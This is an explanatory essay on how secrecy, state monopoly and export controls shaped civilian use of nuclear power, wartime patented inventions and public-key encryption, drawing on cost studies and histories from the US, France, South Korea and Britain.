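Restrictions on civilian nuclear trade can do little to stop a country that doesn't need that trade to build a bomb. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to secret enrichment. In 1983 the CIA identified no weapons programme there and judged that a bomb by the 1990s would depend critically on a foreign reactor. By the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon.

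### The treaty and the forecast

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA safeguards. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. The countries that had already tested a bomb promised not to pass weapons on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty set no deadline.

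The treaty was strict in a different way from the 1946 Act. Congress had treated power reactors like bomb factories and kept both in government hands. The treaty lets a country have as many power reactors as it likes if it admits inspectors. So tight control of the weapon is compatible, at least in principle, with wide civilian use.

The same bargain also weakens the treaty, because members may enrich uranium and separate plutonium if they say it is for peaceful purposes. A patient government can therefore get very close to a bomb without breaking any rule. The early inspections were also easy to evade, because inspectors saw only what governments declared. In the 1990s the IAEA learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme and that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium, all while belonging to the treaty. It then wrote a stricter agreement, the Additional Protocol,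 which about 140 countries have accepted.

These are the countries that have nuclear weapons now. The warhead numbers are estimates by SIPRI (2026) and include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| Country | First test | Warheads, January 2026 | Position under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 5,042 | Recognized nuclear state |
| Russia | 1949 (as the Soviet Union) | 5,420 | Recognized nuclear state |
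| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 | Recognized nuclear state |
| France | 1960 | 370 | Recognized nuclear state |
| China | 1964 | 620 | Recognized nuclear state |
| India | 1974 | 190 | Never joined |
| Israel | None acknowledged; built a bomb by 1967 | 90 | Never joined |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 | Never joined |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 | Joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 |

South Africa also built six bombs, but dismantled them before it joined the treaty in 1991. So every country that has acquired a bomb since 1968 did so from outside the treaty or after leaving it. Membership may have held countries back, or those that wanted a bomb may have stayed out, in which case membership reflected their intentions more than it changed them. Sweden and Taiwan suggest that the second explanation is incomplete, because both had wanted a weapon and both found that they stood to lose civilian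 trade.

In March 1963, when there were four nuclear states, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. According to Asterisk, he was drawing on a secret study from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who expected eight new nuclear states by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China and Israel had bombs by then, and India and South Africa built them later. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never did, although all were rich enough. Pakistan and North Korea, both much poorer, eventually built bombs too, though McNamara's study did not name them.

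Controls don't explain the whole difference between Kennedy's 25 and today's nine. Forecasters tended to assume that any country able to build a bomb would do so. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation, but only a handful had been able to build one by then. Many governments may have decided that a bomb would cost a great deal and make their neighbours more dangerous. Robichaud thinks most of them did weigh it up this way, but adds that alliances, export rules, sanctions and a growing sense that respectable countries do not build bombs changed the calculation.

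Control probably slowed the spread of the bomb, although it did little to limit the size of arsenals. The secret national monopoly accounts for only a small part of that slowdown. The Soviet Union and Britain both had bombs by the end of 1952, and France and China followed by 1964. The later system, which offered civilian technology in exchange for inspection, has a better record, partly because it gave countries a reason to cooperate. It worked best on countries that needed foreign fuel or a foreign protector. North Korea, which never finished a power reactor and had little trade to lose, was much harder to stop.

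## Why did nuclear power stall after the monopoly ended?

By the end of 1964, American companies could own both reactors and their fuel. If the state monopoly had been holding nuclear electricity back, its end should have set off a rush of building. A rush did follow, and it lasted about ten years. Between 1975 and 2000, utilities ordered only nine more reactors and cancelled all nine, along with many they had ordered earlier.

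The boom and the stall both happened under private ownership, which is a problem for the simple claim that state control caused the stall. Its defenders have to identify something that outlasted the monopoly, such as public fear or a peculiar system of regulation, and show that it caused the stall.

### Twelve years of orders

General Electric and Westinghouse stopped selling nuclear plants at fixed "turnkey" prices in the middle of 1966. Utilities ordered 44 more without a fixed price over the next year and a half, according to the Department of Energy. In the 12 years after the first private order in 1963, they ordered another 222 gigawatts of capacity, where a gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor, and eventually finished about half of it. Seventeen years after its first commercial nuclear plant, the country was adding more than 10 gigawatts of nuclear capacity a year, a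 rate that wind took 37 years to reach and natural gas took 49.

Nobody knew what nuclear plants would cost. About 45 utilities had ordered or built a reactor before the first one financed entirely with private money, Oyster Creek, started up in late 1969. The only prices they had seen were for turnkey plants, on which the manufacturers were losing a lot of money.

Most of the buyers were also beginners. Of the 61 utilities that owned reactors, 31 bought just one. Only six did their own design work and seven managed their own construction. The others hired a reactor maker, a design firm and one or more builders. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* describes contracts that varied from plant to plant, with the designer supervising the builder at some and the utility doing so at others.

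The government also remained involved in the industry. The Price-Anderson Act still limited liability for accidents, and General Electric and Westinghouse had told Congress they would not sell commercial reactors without such protection. The value of that limit is very uncertain. The lowest estimate the Department of Energy cites implies that it was worth about $14 billion up to 2005. That is slightly more than the $12.7 billion the AEC is known to have spent on civilian reactor research between 1954 and 1972 (both figures in 2010 dollars).

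### Why the orders stopped

American demand for electricity grew by an average of 7.4% a year before the oil embargo of 1973 and by 2.9% a year afterwards. Over ten years, demand doubles at the earlier rate but rises by only a third at the later one. A utility that had ordered reactors expecting the earlier growth to continue therefore needed less than a third of the new capacity it had planned.

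Meanwhile, plants that utilities finished after 1975 took more than twice as long to build, on average, as earlier ones. The longer construction times would have been expensive anyway, but very high interest rates in the late 1970s and early 1980s made them even more so.

Suppose a station would cost $5 billion if a company could build it overnight. If the company borrows the money at interest rate *r* and spends it evenly over *T* years, the bill at completion is the overnight cost multiplied by (e^(*rT*) − 1)/(*rT*). The physical station is the same in every row of this table.

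| Construction time | Interest rate | Bill at completion | Share that is interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5% | $5.7 billion | 12% |
| 5 years | 10% | $6.5 billion | 23% |
| 12 years | 5% | $6.9 billion | 27% |
| 12 years | 10% | $9.7 billion | 48% |

The last row is close to what happened. Interest made up 46% of the upfront cost of an average American reactor, according to Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*.

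Critics of the AEC thought it promoted nuclear power more eagerly than it regulated it, and in 1974 Congress abolished the agency. Congress gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had no duty to promote the industry, and gave research, including weapons work, to another agency. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the NRC ordered design changes, even at half-built plants.

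The stall began before the Three Mile Island accident, which often gets the blame for it. New orders had almost stopped by 1975. In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) point out that utilities had made 40% of their cancellations before the accident, though they accept that the accident raised costs afterwards.

### The quarrel over costs

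Economists have argued for years about whether reactors inevitably get more expensive as countries build more of them. Most of the early evidence came from the United States and France. In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus expanded the evidence to 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. According to the Breakthrough Institute's summary, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, costs rose very steeply in the United States, rose more gently in most other countries, and fell in South Korea. The researchers concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive.

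The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* cites a finding that costs rose by 190%, nearly tripling, among the 48 American reactors started after 1967 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident. Among the 51 finished after the accident, costs rose by a further 50 to 200%. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* gives the extremes as roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s and nearly $11,000 for plants finished after 1979.

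Two groups of critics objected that Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus had counted only overnight costs, which leave out interest and therefore hide most of what delays add to the cost. Koomey and colleagues added that the study's graphs show costs rising since the 1970s almost everywhere except South Korea, where the numbers came from the utility that builds the reactors and no outsider had audited them. Gilbert and colleagues noticed that the number of Korean reactors varies between 24 and 28 within the paper, and suspected that some of the costs were forecasts for plants still under construction.

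Gilbert and colleagues also cite data on cost overruns. In a sample of 180 reactors, 97% went over budget. The average overrun was 117%, compared with 71% for hydroelectric dams, 13% for coal, gas and similar plants, and 1% for solar farms.

In *Apples and oranges*, Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied that their critics had confused the trend in actual costs with the accuracy of estimates. They have a point, since a country's reactors can get steadily cheaper even if every one goes over budget. But investors have to worry about both, and overnight cost is a poor guide to what a utility must pay when construction takes 12 years.

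Both sides agree that the cost trend depends heavily on the country. Koomey and colleagues think there is no single trend for all reactors, only national ones that reflect each country's institutions, laws and technology. If the physics of fission inevitably made nuclear power unaffordable, the national cost records ought to look more alike.

### Rules or managers?

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed explanation of what went wrong in the United States. It covers the four standard designs that Americans built in the largest numbers. Costs rose as utilities built more plants of each design, contrary to the widespread assumption that the tenth plant will be cheaper than the first. For three of the four designs, the first plant was the cheapest.

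They then split the cost of one common type, a Westinghouse pressurized water reactor, into 61 accounts to see which ones grew between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as head-office engineers, site supervisors, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, caused 72% of the increase. The reactor's basic design had hardly changed, but building it had come to require far more people to plan, check and redo the work.

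This result does not show whether the rules or the managers were to blame, because new rules create a lot of planning, checking and redoing. A 1988 government cost database, which Eash-Gates and colleagues quote, lists causes of both kinds: the spread of safety standards, nervous overreaction to them by owners and designers, designs that changed during construction, and the low morale that resulted from all of this.

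One study examined why the containment building, the airtight shell of steel and concrete around the reactor, became more expensive between 1976 and 2017. It attributed about 30% of the increase to safety staff and procedures interfering directly with work on the site, and another 30% or so to changes that needed research and development. It attributed the remaining 40% or so to crews becoming less productive, which it calls "worsening despite doing". In one survey of six sites, workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, and a shortage of tools and materials accounted for about a quarter of the lost time.

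The 30% is probably too low an estimate of regulation's share, because some of the design work also served safety goals and crews that have to redo work to satisfy inspectors may well lose morale. But the direct costs of the containment building were only 3 to 4% of a plant's total in the years up to 1987, so these shares are not conclusive for the whole industry.

Others blame the stall almost entirely on the NRC. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* disputes the popular theory that American costs rose because every plant was different. Two companies supplied most American reactors, and their designs were variations on two basic types. South Korea built nine imported reactors of three different designs before settling on its own, and those nine cost about as much as many of the standardized ones that followed. The paper argues that variety in design is therefore unlikely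 to explain the rise in American costs.

The argument weakens the case for standardization more than it proves the regulator was at fault. The St Lucie 2 reactor in Florida is evidence against blaming the NRC alone. It was under construction when the Three Mile Island accident happened and had to meet the same new rules as other reactors of its time. Its owner finished it in six years for $3,100 per kilowatt, while other utilities were taking twice as long and spending two or three times as much.

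Weak demand probably explains most of the missing orders after 1975, since few utilities would have bought reactors they did not need, however low the price. Regulation and bad management explain why the half-built plants became so expensive, and high interest rates multiplied the effect of both. No study has divided the blame more precisely for the industry as a whole, and perhaps none can, because the causes are so entangled.

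Recent experience supports the view that management matters a great deal. In 2013 construction began on two reactors at the Vogtle site in Georgia, the first American project in decades to be completed from scratch. The NRC had streamlined its licensing, and the federal government had guaranteed $8.3 billion of loans. The owners expected to pay about $14 billion. They finished the second reactor in 2024, seven years late, at a total cost of more than $30 billion. The owners of a sister project in South Carolina, VC Summer, spent $9 billion before abandoning it in 2017.

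Both projects used large prefabricated modules that were supposed to save labour. According to Eash-Gates and colleagues, their crews installed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed.

### Did the bomb leave a legacy of dread?

None of these explanations includes the bomb, but Matthew Yglesias, who wrote the Slow Boring essay on the Manhattan Project, thinks it is part of why nuclear power stalled. In his account, nuclear power's military origins harmed it slowly, through the law and public feeling.

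The legal half of the argument is that Congress gave reactors their own regulator because they began as weapons technology. A regulator responsible only for reactors will try to make them as safe as possible, and has no reason to consider what people will burn instead. If nuclear power had developed as an ordinary way to make electricity, state utility commissions and later the Environmental Protection Agency would have regulated it alongside coal. Yglesias thinks they would have held both to the same safety standard. Because coal smoke kills many people, coal would have had to clean up at great expense, and nuclear power would gradually have displaced it.

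Yglesias's proposal for an integrated energy regulator is attractive, but separate regulation has some problems as an explanation for the stall. Nuclear power had its own regulator during both the boom and the stall, so having a separate regulator cannot explain why the boom ended. Countries that never built a bomb, such as Japan, Sweden and Germany, also set up special bodies to oversee reactors, which suggests that radiation would have led to a special regulator even without the bomb. Congress did put coal under the Environmental Protection Agency, but the Clean Air Act of 1970 exempted most existing coal plants from the standards for new ones, so the integrated regulator Yglesias imagines might not have been tough on coal.

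His point about public feeling rests on surveys in which people become more favourable to nuclear energy when the question mentions generating electricity. The researchers he quotes add that studies often find people associating nuclear energy with nuclear weapons. But they also think many opinions on the subject are weakly held, which gives his point less support, because a deep dread dating from Hiroshima should not fade when two words are added to a question.

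A fixed association with bombs also can't explain how much public opinion of nuclear power has moved. In Gallup's polls, 44% of Americans favoured nuclear energy in 2016 and 61% did in 2025. The history of the atomic bomb was the same in both years, but energy prices and concern about the climate had changed.

Japan is an even harder case, because it built more than 50 reactors despite being the only country to have suffered a nuclear attack. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite work showing that Japanese construction costs stayed roughly stable from 1980 to 2011. People may well associate reactors with bombs, and that association may well have helped protest movements in Germany and elsewhere. But whether it stops reactors from being built seems to depend on how much say the public has, and the French public had as little as any.

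### France after 1974

If the critics' theory were right, civilian nuclear power should have stalled in France. The French state controlled nuclear technology tightly and wanted a bomb first. A single agency, the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), handled both military and civilian research, and its early power reactors were developed from the ones that made plutonium for weapons. By 1969, nine years after its first bomb test, France had just three commercial reactors.

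France then built 58 more reactors in under thirty years. By 2000 they supplied close to 80% of the country's electricity, a share no other large country has approached. *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler, 2009) gives the fullest account of how this happened and what it cost.

The turning point was a dispute within the French state. The CEA, which made the country's bombs and had chosen its first reactors, wanted to continue with its own gas-graphite design. Électricité de France (EDF), the nationalized utility that would have to run the reactors, wanted the larger light-water type that Westinghouse was selling. EDF won in 1970 and so chose the type used for France's most important reactors.

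When oil prices jumped in 1973, French officials already had a plan. The prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced that France would order about 13 gigawatts of nuclear capacity within two years, and for much of the decade EDF ordered five or six reactors a year. It bought them in batches of a standard design and managed construction with its own engineers. Marcel Boiteux, who ran EDF, recalled that they filed clever improvements for the next series, "but right now, we change nothing."

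| Series | Size (megawatts) | Reactors | Construction period | Average time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 900 | 6 | 1971–1979 | 63 months |
| CP1 | 900 | 18 | 1974–1985 | 65 months |
| CP2 | 900 | 10 | 1976–1987 | 67 months |
| P4 | 1,300 | 8 | 1977–1986 | 78 months |
| P'4 | 1,300 | 12 | 1979–1993 | 90 months |
| N4 | 1,500 | 4 | 1984–1999 | 126 months |

The average over the whole programme was 76 months. A comparable sample of American reactors took 108.

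Even so, French reactors became more expensive. The government published no costs for individual plants, so Grubler's *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010) estimates them by spreading EDF's total investment in each year over the reactors under construction, assuming that spending on each one rises to a peak and then falls. By this method, a kilowatt of capacity cost about 4,200 francs in 1974, 7,000 in 1984 and 10,000 in 1990, at 1998 prices. For the last four reactors it cost about 14,500, roughly three and a half times the 1974 figure. Grubler called this increase "negative learning by doing".

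The rise may have been smaller, according to more detailed figures that the French audit court released in 2012. Koomey and colleagues, who include Grubler, reject those figures because the court left out €10 billion of engineering and other expenses. Eash-Gates and colleagues mention a finding that costs in France fell when the same firm built the same model repeatedly, which fits the table above. On either set of figures, the French did much better than the Americans, and they did best while they were copying existing designs.

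The last two rows of the table show what happened when they stopped. The CEA still wanted a purely French reactor, and the N4 was the result. It had trouble with its pipes and digital controls, it took twice as long to build as the early models, and France never exported one. Grubler thinks safety had little to do with the changes. The utility wanted bigger reactors, manufacturers wanted French parts, and the CEA wanted to lead the world in technology.

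This lends some support to the critics of state control. France bought a reactor design that American companies and the US Navy had already debugged, and its planners were very good at reproducing it but much worse at inventing one. A state monopoly that wants electricity may therefore be excellent at building 34 copies of a known design but poor at finding out which design to build.

Planners also make large mistakes. In 1973 a government commission forecast that France would use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used only 430. American utilities had made much the same mistake, but they could cancel their reactor orders, and many did. France kept building, and ended up exporting about a fifth of its nuclear output and encouraging people to heat their homes with electricity. In the early 1980s EDF's debts were almost twice its annual revenue. Superphénix, a large breeder reactor,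 cost some 65 billion francs over its life and ran only intermittently before the government abandoned it in 1997.

The regulatory stability that kept French costs down existed partly because nobody was in a position to object. Opposition grew in the mid-1970s and then faded, partly because it became obvious that nothing would change the policy. François Mitterrand promised a referendum on nuclear power before he won the presidency in 1981, but Parliament debated it for two days instead, and the programme continued at a slower pace. Grubler found no documented case between 1970 and 1999 in which the safety regulators acted independently of the institutions they were supposed to oversee.

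### South Korea, China and the form of control

South Korea's nuclear industry resembles France's, but the country has no nuclear weapons. One state-controlled company, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, designs, builds and owns all the reactors. It began with imports and later developed its own model. By the company's own figures, costs halved between the first reactor, begun in 1971, and the most recent, which cost about $2,000 per kilowatt. Gilbert and colleagues point out that this is still at the high end of what reactors cost around the world in the 1970s. There is also some reason to distrust the company, since investigators discovered in 2012 and 2013 that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of its parts.

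China has followed the same approach on a larger scale, with state-owned companies repeatedly building mature designs, as the Breakthrough Institute's *Not Dead Yet* describes. It builds faster than most countries, though outsiders can verify few of its costs. It was slower with the four reactors it bought of a then-untried design, later used at Vogtle. The first took nine years, not much less than Vogtle's first. State ownership didn't prevent the problems of a new design, but it allowed China to withstand them and keep building. Nuclear power still provides only about 5% of Chinese electricity, because China builds so much generating capacity of other kinds.

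| | Who owned the reactors | What happened to construction costs | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61 utilities, mostly private | Rose up to tenfold between the 1960s and 1980s | Yes |
| France | One state utility | Rose about 3.5 times, on Grubler's estimate | Yes |
| Japan | Several private utilities | Roughly stable from 1980 to 2011 | No |
| South Korea | One state-controlled company | Fell by half, on the company's figures | No |

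How strictly the state controlled nuclear technology explains little of the variation in this table. The French state and the American state of 1947 both owned everything, but France built a vast industry and America built almost no power stations. Private utilities did badly in America and tolerably well in Japan. France also shows that a country with nuclear weapons can succeed with civilian reactors, though the two countries without weapons did have steadier costs.

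The form of control looks more important, especially who the controlling body regards as its customer. The AEC was a civilian agency, but its main customer was the armed forces. EDF's customers wanted electricity, and it answered to a government that wanted to stop importing oil. It also helped if one organization built the same design many times under stable rules. Britain, like France, had a state utility and a bomb, but it split the work on its second generation of reactors among three rival consortia with different designs, and the reactors were slow to build and expensive.

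France shows that strict state control of a military technology does not always stall its civilian use. Five or six countries are too few to prove much more than that. France also had little coal or oil of its own, while America had plenty of both, so the French had a stronger reason to persist with nuclear power whatever their institutions.

### Loosening the rules again

In mid-2025 more than sixty reactors were under construction, about half of them in China. India was building six and Britain two, and Russia's state nuclear company was building four each in Egypt and Turkey. The United States was building none. France connected its newest reactor, Flamanville 3, in December 2024, 12 years late and at about four times its original budget, although EDF was again fully state-owned. The French industry had evidently lost the skills it had in the 1980s during two decades with little to build.

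President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power in May 2025. They set goals of raising American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050 and having ten large reactors under construction by 2030. Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its assumption that even tiny doses of radiation do some harm. He also ordered the Army to have a reactor running at a domestic base by September 2028, which would again make the armed forces an early customer.

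Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected that the orders would weaken the NRC's independence and make accidents more likely. His fear gained some support in June, when Trump dismissed commissioner Christopher Hanson. An accident would harm the industry as well as people living near the plant, just as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island hurt the owners of half-built plants.

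Faster licensing might also make little difference. The NRC licensed the Vogtle reactors in February 2012, and the owners then took 11 years to get the first one into service. A deadline for the regulator would not have sped up construction. The administration seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. In October 2025 it agreed with the owners of Westinghouse to arrange financing for at least $80 billion of new reactors in return for a share of the profits, which is closer to Messmer's approach than to a free market.

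## What happened to civilian use when secrecy and export limits were imposed or lifted?

The law's effect on nuclear power is hard to isolate because governments changed the rules slowly, while fuel prices, interest rates and military demand also changed. Some other technologies allow clearer comparisons. On November 30, 1945, for example, the US Patent Office lifted nearly all the secrecy orders it had imposed on inventors during the war.

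### Wartime patents

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, traced what happened to the secret inventions and the firms that owned them. In July 1940, Congress had given the Patent Office the power to order that inventions be kept secret. Examiners sent any application that touched on defence to a special office, where staff from several agencies read it. If any agency asked for secrecy, the applicant got a letter forbidding disclosure. The applicant received no patent while the order lasted, could not appeal, and from 1941 risked two years in prison for disclosing the invention. The government might pay for using the invention, but only if it eventually granted a patent.

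By June 1945 the patent office had issued 11,182 secrecy orders, roughly one for every 25 applications. The orders covered 45% of the cryptography patents filed between 1939 and 1945, 38% of those in radar and 29% of those in synthetic resins and rubber. By the end of 1945 fewer than 800 orders remained in force, most of them on nuclear inventions.

Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents because officials had exempted them from the mass release. His results therefore do not measure the effect of nuclear secrecy, which was stricter and had no general release date.

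A simple comparison of secret and open patents would be misleading, because officials chose the more important inventions to seal. Later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as typical patents from the same field and year. Gross avoided this problem in his study of firms by including only patent holders that had received at least one secrecy order and had filed patents before the war. He then tested whether those with a larger share of sealed applications behaved differently afterwards.

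The table compares patent holders whose wartime applications in a given field were all kept secret with those that had almost none kept secret. It shows the difference between the two, in percentage points, in how much their chance of filing any patent in that field changed after the war from its 1930 to 1934 level.

| Patent holders | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27 | −30 | −25 |
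| Without wartime research contracts | −40 | −38 | −26 |
| With wartime research contracts | +12* | +9* | +3* |
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67 | −65 | −40 |
| 20 or more patents before 1940 | −22* | −18* | −18* |

\* Statistically indistinguishable from zero.

These effects are large, but they come mainly from the holders with the highest share of sealed applications. The difference between the second and third rows matters most for the steering claim. Firms with a government research contract had a customer for their secret inventions and could get permission to show them to military suppliers, while firms without one could not sell theirs and were more likely to leave the field. Secrecy orders therefore drove out inventors who were not already working for the war effort. This is more direct evidence of steering than the AEC's budget, because Gross can compare firms that the law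 affected to different degrees.

Some of these firms may have kept inventing but relied on trade secrets instead of patents. Gross doubts that this explains the results, because large firms, which could have switched most easily, reacted least. He is less sure why the effect lasted 15 years. Firms that had moved their research elsewhere may have found it expensive to move back. Congress also made the secrecy power permanent in 1951, so inventors in sensitive fields still had some reason to worry. The patent office has used the power much less since then. Between 2005 and 2015 it issued 1,171 orders, about one for every 5,000 applications.

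Gross compared secret patents from early and late in the war to see whether secrecy held back other inventors. A secret application from 1940 took about two and a half years longer to become a patent than open applications in the same field, while one from 1945 took hardly any longer. If secrecy hinders later work, it should have hindered work that built on the 1940 inventions more than work that built on the 1945 ones.

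Gross found no such effect across all secret patents. But among holders without research contracts, a secret patent filed in 1945 was 13 percentage points more likely to receive at least one later citation than one filed in 1940, after he adjusted for the difference between those years among open patents. About 86% of all patents in this group received at least one citation. He found no similar pattern among inventions that officials had considered for secrecy but decided not to keep secret, or in firms' citations of their own earlier patents, which they knew about even when the patents were secret. These results support his view that secrecy caused the difference.

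Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the original. The difference then faded, so other inventors seem to have caught up. The evidence on those early years is incomplete, though, because the Patent Office only began printing citations in February 1947.

Gross also looked for effects on products. He searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company, for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in the titles of patents filed between 1940 and 1945.

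| Catalogue | Terms from open patents (of 527) | Terms from secret patents (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 40 (8%) | 2 (4%) |
| 1944 | 50 (9%) | 0 |
| 1946 | 59 (11%) | 1 (2%) |
| 1949 | 61 (12%) | 3 (7%) |
| 1955–56 | 81 (15%) | 6 (13%) |

The pattern is what one would expect if secrecy kept products off the market for a few years. But at the rate for open patents, only about four secret terms would have appeared in 1944 and five in 1946, so the finding rests on about eight missing terms. Most of the effect also came from other companies' patents, so Du Pont may simply have been unable to license or buy their inventions.

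The secrecy orders seem to have worked. Gross took words that first appeared in patent titles during the war, including "radar" and "penicillin", and tracked their use in later patents and a large collection of digitized books. Words from secret patents were no more common than other new words until 1945, when their use jumped. Wartime classification must also have helped keep these words out of print, and word counts can't show what foreign spies learned.

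The main gap in the evidence that control slows civilian use is the effect of secrecy on whole technologies. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, apart from a dip between 1946 and 1948. Gross thinks the total damage may have been limited but cannot measure it, because no comparable group of fields escaped the orders. Secrecy clearly hurt some firms, but others may have done much of the work those firms gave up.

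### A discovery the British kept secret

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages generally had to agree on a secret key beforehand. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, found a method that removed this need, now called public-key cryptography. Each person has two related keys: a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key that only they can use to decrypt it.

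The best-known version, RSA, works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy and recovering them from the product is very hard. Suppose the recipient picks two small primes, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient uses the primes to work out a matching private exponent, 7. Raising 31 to the seventh power and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. An eavesdropper who could split 33 into 3 and 11 could also find the private exponent, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

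James Ellis of GCHQ wrote in January 1970 that public-key encryption was possible. Schneier (1998) reports in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that his colleague Clifford Cocks described what was essentially RSA in a classified paper in 1973, and that Malcolm Williamson found a related method the next year. GCHQ revealed none of this until December 1997.

By the time GCHQ disclosed its work, public-key cryptography was already in wide use. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had published the idea in 1976, unaware of the British work, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman then devised the RSA algorithm. GCHQ's secrecy therefore delayed civilian use by three or four years at most.

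Schneier, a cryptographer, thinks GCHQ found the mathematics but missed its significance. An army can pass keys down its chain of command, and soldiers rarely need to send secret messages to strangers, whereas businesses often do. Hannigan (2016), a former director of GCHQ, says in *Front doors and strong locks* that Ellis started looking for an alternative to delivering secret keys because delivery was so expensive during the Cold War. On this account, GCHQ understood at least part of the problem, but computing was still too costly for it to make much use of the answer. Hannigan also admits that the agency was "not instinctively keen to share" its work with academics.

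Both accounts give some support to FEE's argument that a planner can choose only among the uses he has thought of. In this case, secrecy delayed military as well as civilian use. Despite the military's head start, its first device to use public-key methods, a secure telephone, appeared in the 1980s, according to Schneier, long after academics had published the technique.

Secrecy did little damage to civilian cryptography because GCHQ could silence only its own staff. Diffie and Hellman didn't need uranium or a government laboratory, and no law like the Restricted Data rule for nuclear research made it a crime to publish their idea.

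### Export limits on encryption

Once the ideas were public, the US government tried to control the products. It treated most encryption as a munition, so companies needed a State Department licence to export it. The National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, advised on the licences and had an interest in being able to read foreign messages. Americans could legally use any encryption within the United States.

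From 1992, companies could export mass-market software fairly easily if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all. Each extra bit doubles that number, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values and a 128-bit key about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many.

In the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), an expert committee found that these limits also weakened encryption inside the United States. Netscape sold a version of its popular web browser with strong encryption in shops, but offered one with weak encryption for download because foreigners could download it too. Downloading was easier, so far more Americans used the weak version. Microsoft planned to ship a new version of Windows NT with weak 40-bit encryption everywhere. American technology companies made about half their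 sales abroad, and most found it cheaper to support one product than two.

Companies also complained that they could not predict which products would get a licence. Officials could refuse one for classified reasons, and companies could not appeal to an independent body. Government contacts told one company to expect quick approval to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices, but it was still waiting more than a year later. The committee thought small companies were most likely to leave encryption out of their products, because they had no lawyers to guide them through licensing. Small firms had also reacted most strongly to the wartime secrecy orders.

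The government mainly wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption, and it probably succeeded for a while. The Federal Bureau of Investigation told the committee that the controls "may well have slowed" the spread of encryption products within the United States. The cost was much harder to estimate. The affected market could have been worth anywhere from several hundred million to many tens of billions of dollars a year, a range so wide that the committee considered it nearly useless for making policy.

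President Clinton's administration relaxed the rules in stages, which the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* sets out.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| Late 1996 | The Commerce Department takes over commercial encryption. Companies can export 56-bit products if they promise to develop "key recovery", a way for authorities to obtain a spare key, within two years. |
| 1998 | Companies can export 56-bit products without that promise, and stronger ones to insurers, health providers and some online merchants. |
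| January 2000 | Companies can export keys of any length to most customers after a technical review, except in seven countries that the US accuses of supporting terrorism. |
| October 2000 | The government drops most of the remaining restrictions on exports to 23 countries, including the members of the European Union. |

The administration was under pressure from software companies and the courts. In May 1999, in a case brought by the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, a federal appeals court ruled that the restrictions on publishing encryption code violated the right to free speech. Foreign competition was also growing. Even so, the U.S. Department of Commerce argued in 2001 that the remaining controls could be very effective because a small group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption.

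The new rules may have helped online shopping grow. New America's *With Encryption Once Again under threat, OTI explores history of the crypto wars*, a think tank statement, says that the government's acceptance of strong encryption set the stage for "massive growth" in the internet economy. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the foundation behind the Signal messaging app, similarly argues that commerce and corporate databases could not have grown as they did without strong encryption, but she regrets that mass surveillance by companies grew with them.

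Bernstein disputes this on the cr.yp.to blog (2024). He thinks that customers came for convenience and low prices, and that export controls on encryption made online shopping less safe but did not stop it. Amazon's revenue rose from $15.75 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999, while the controls were still in force. At the time, 95% of encrypted web connections relied on 512-bit RSA, which was already weak.

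Bernstein's scepticism carries some weight because he had an incentive to claim that his own legal victory had made online commerce possible. Export limits mostly left civilians with weaker security. One company's sales count against the idea that the limits stalled civilian use, though they cannot show how much faster the whole market might have grown with better security.

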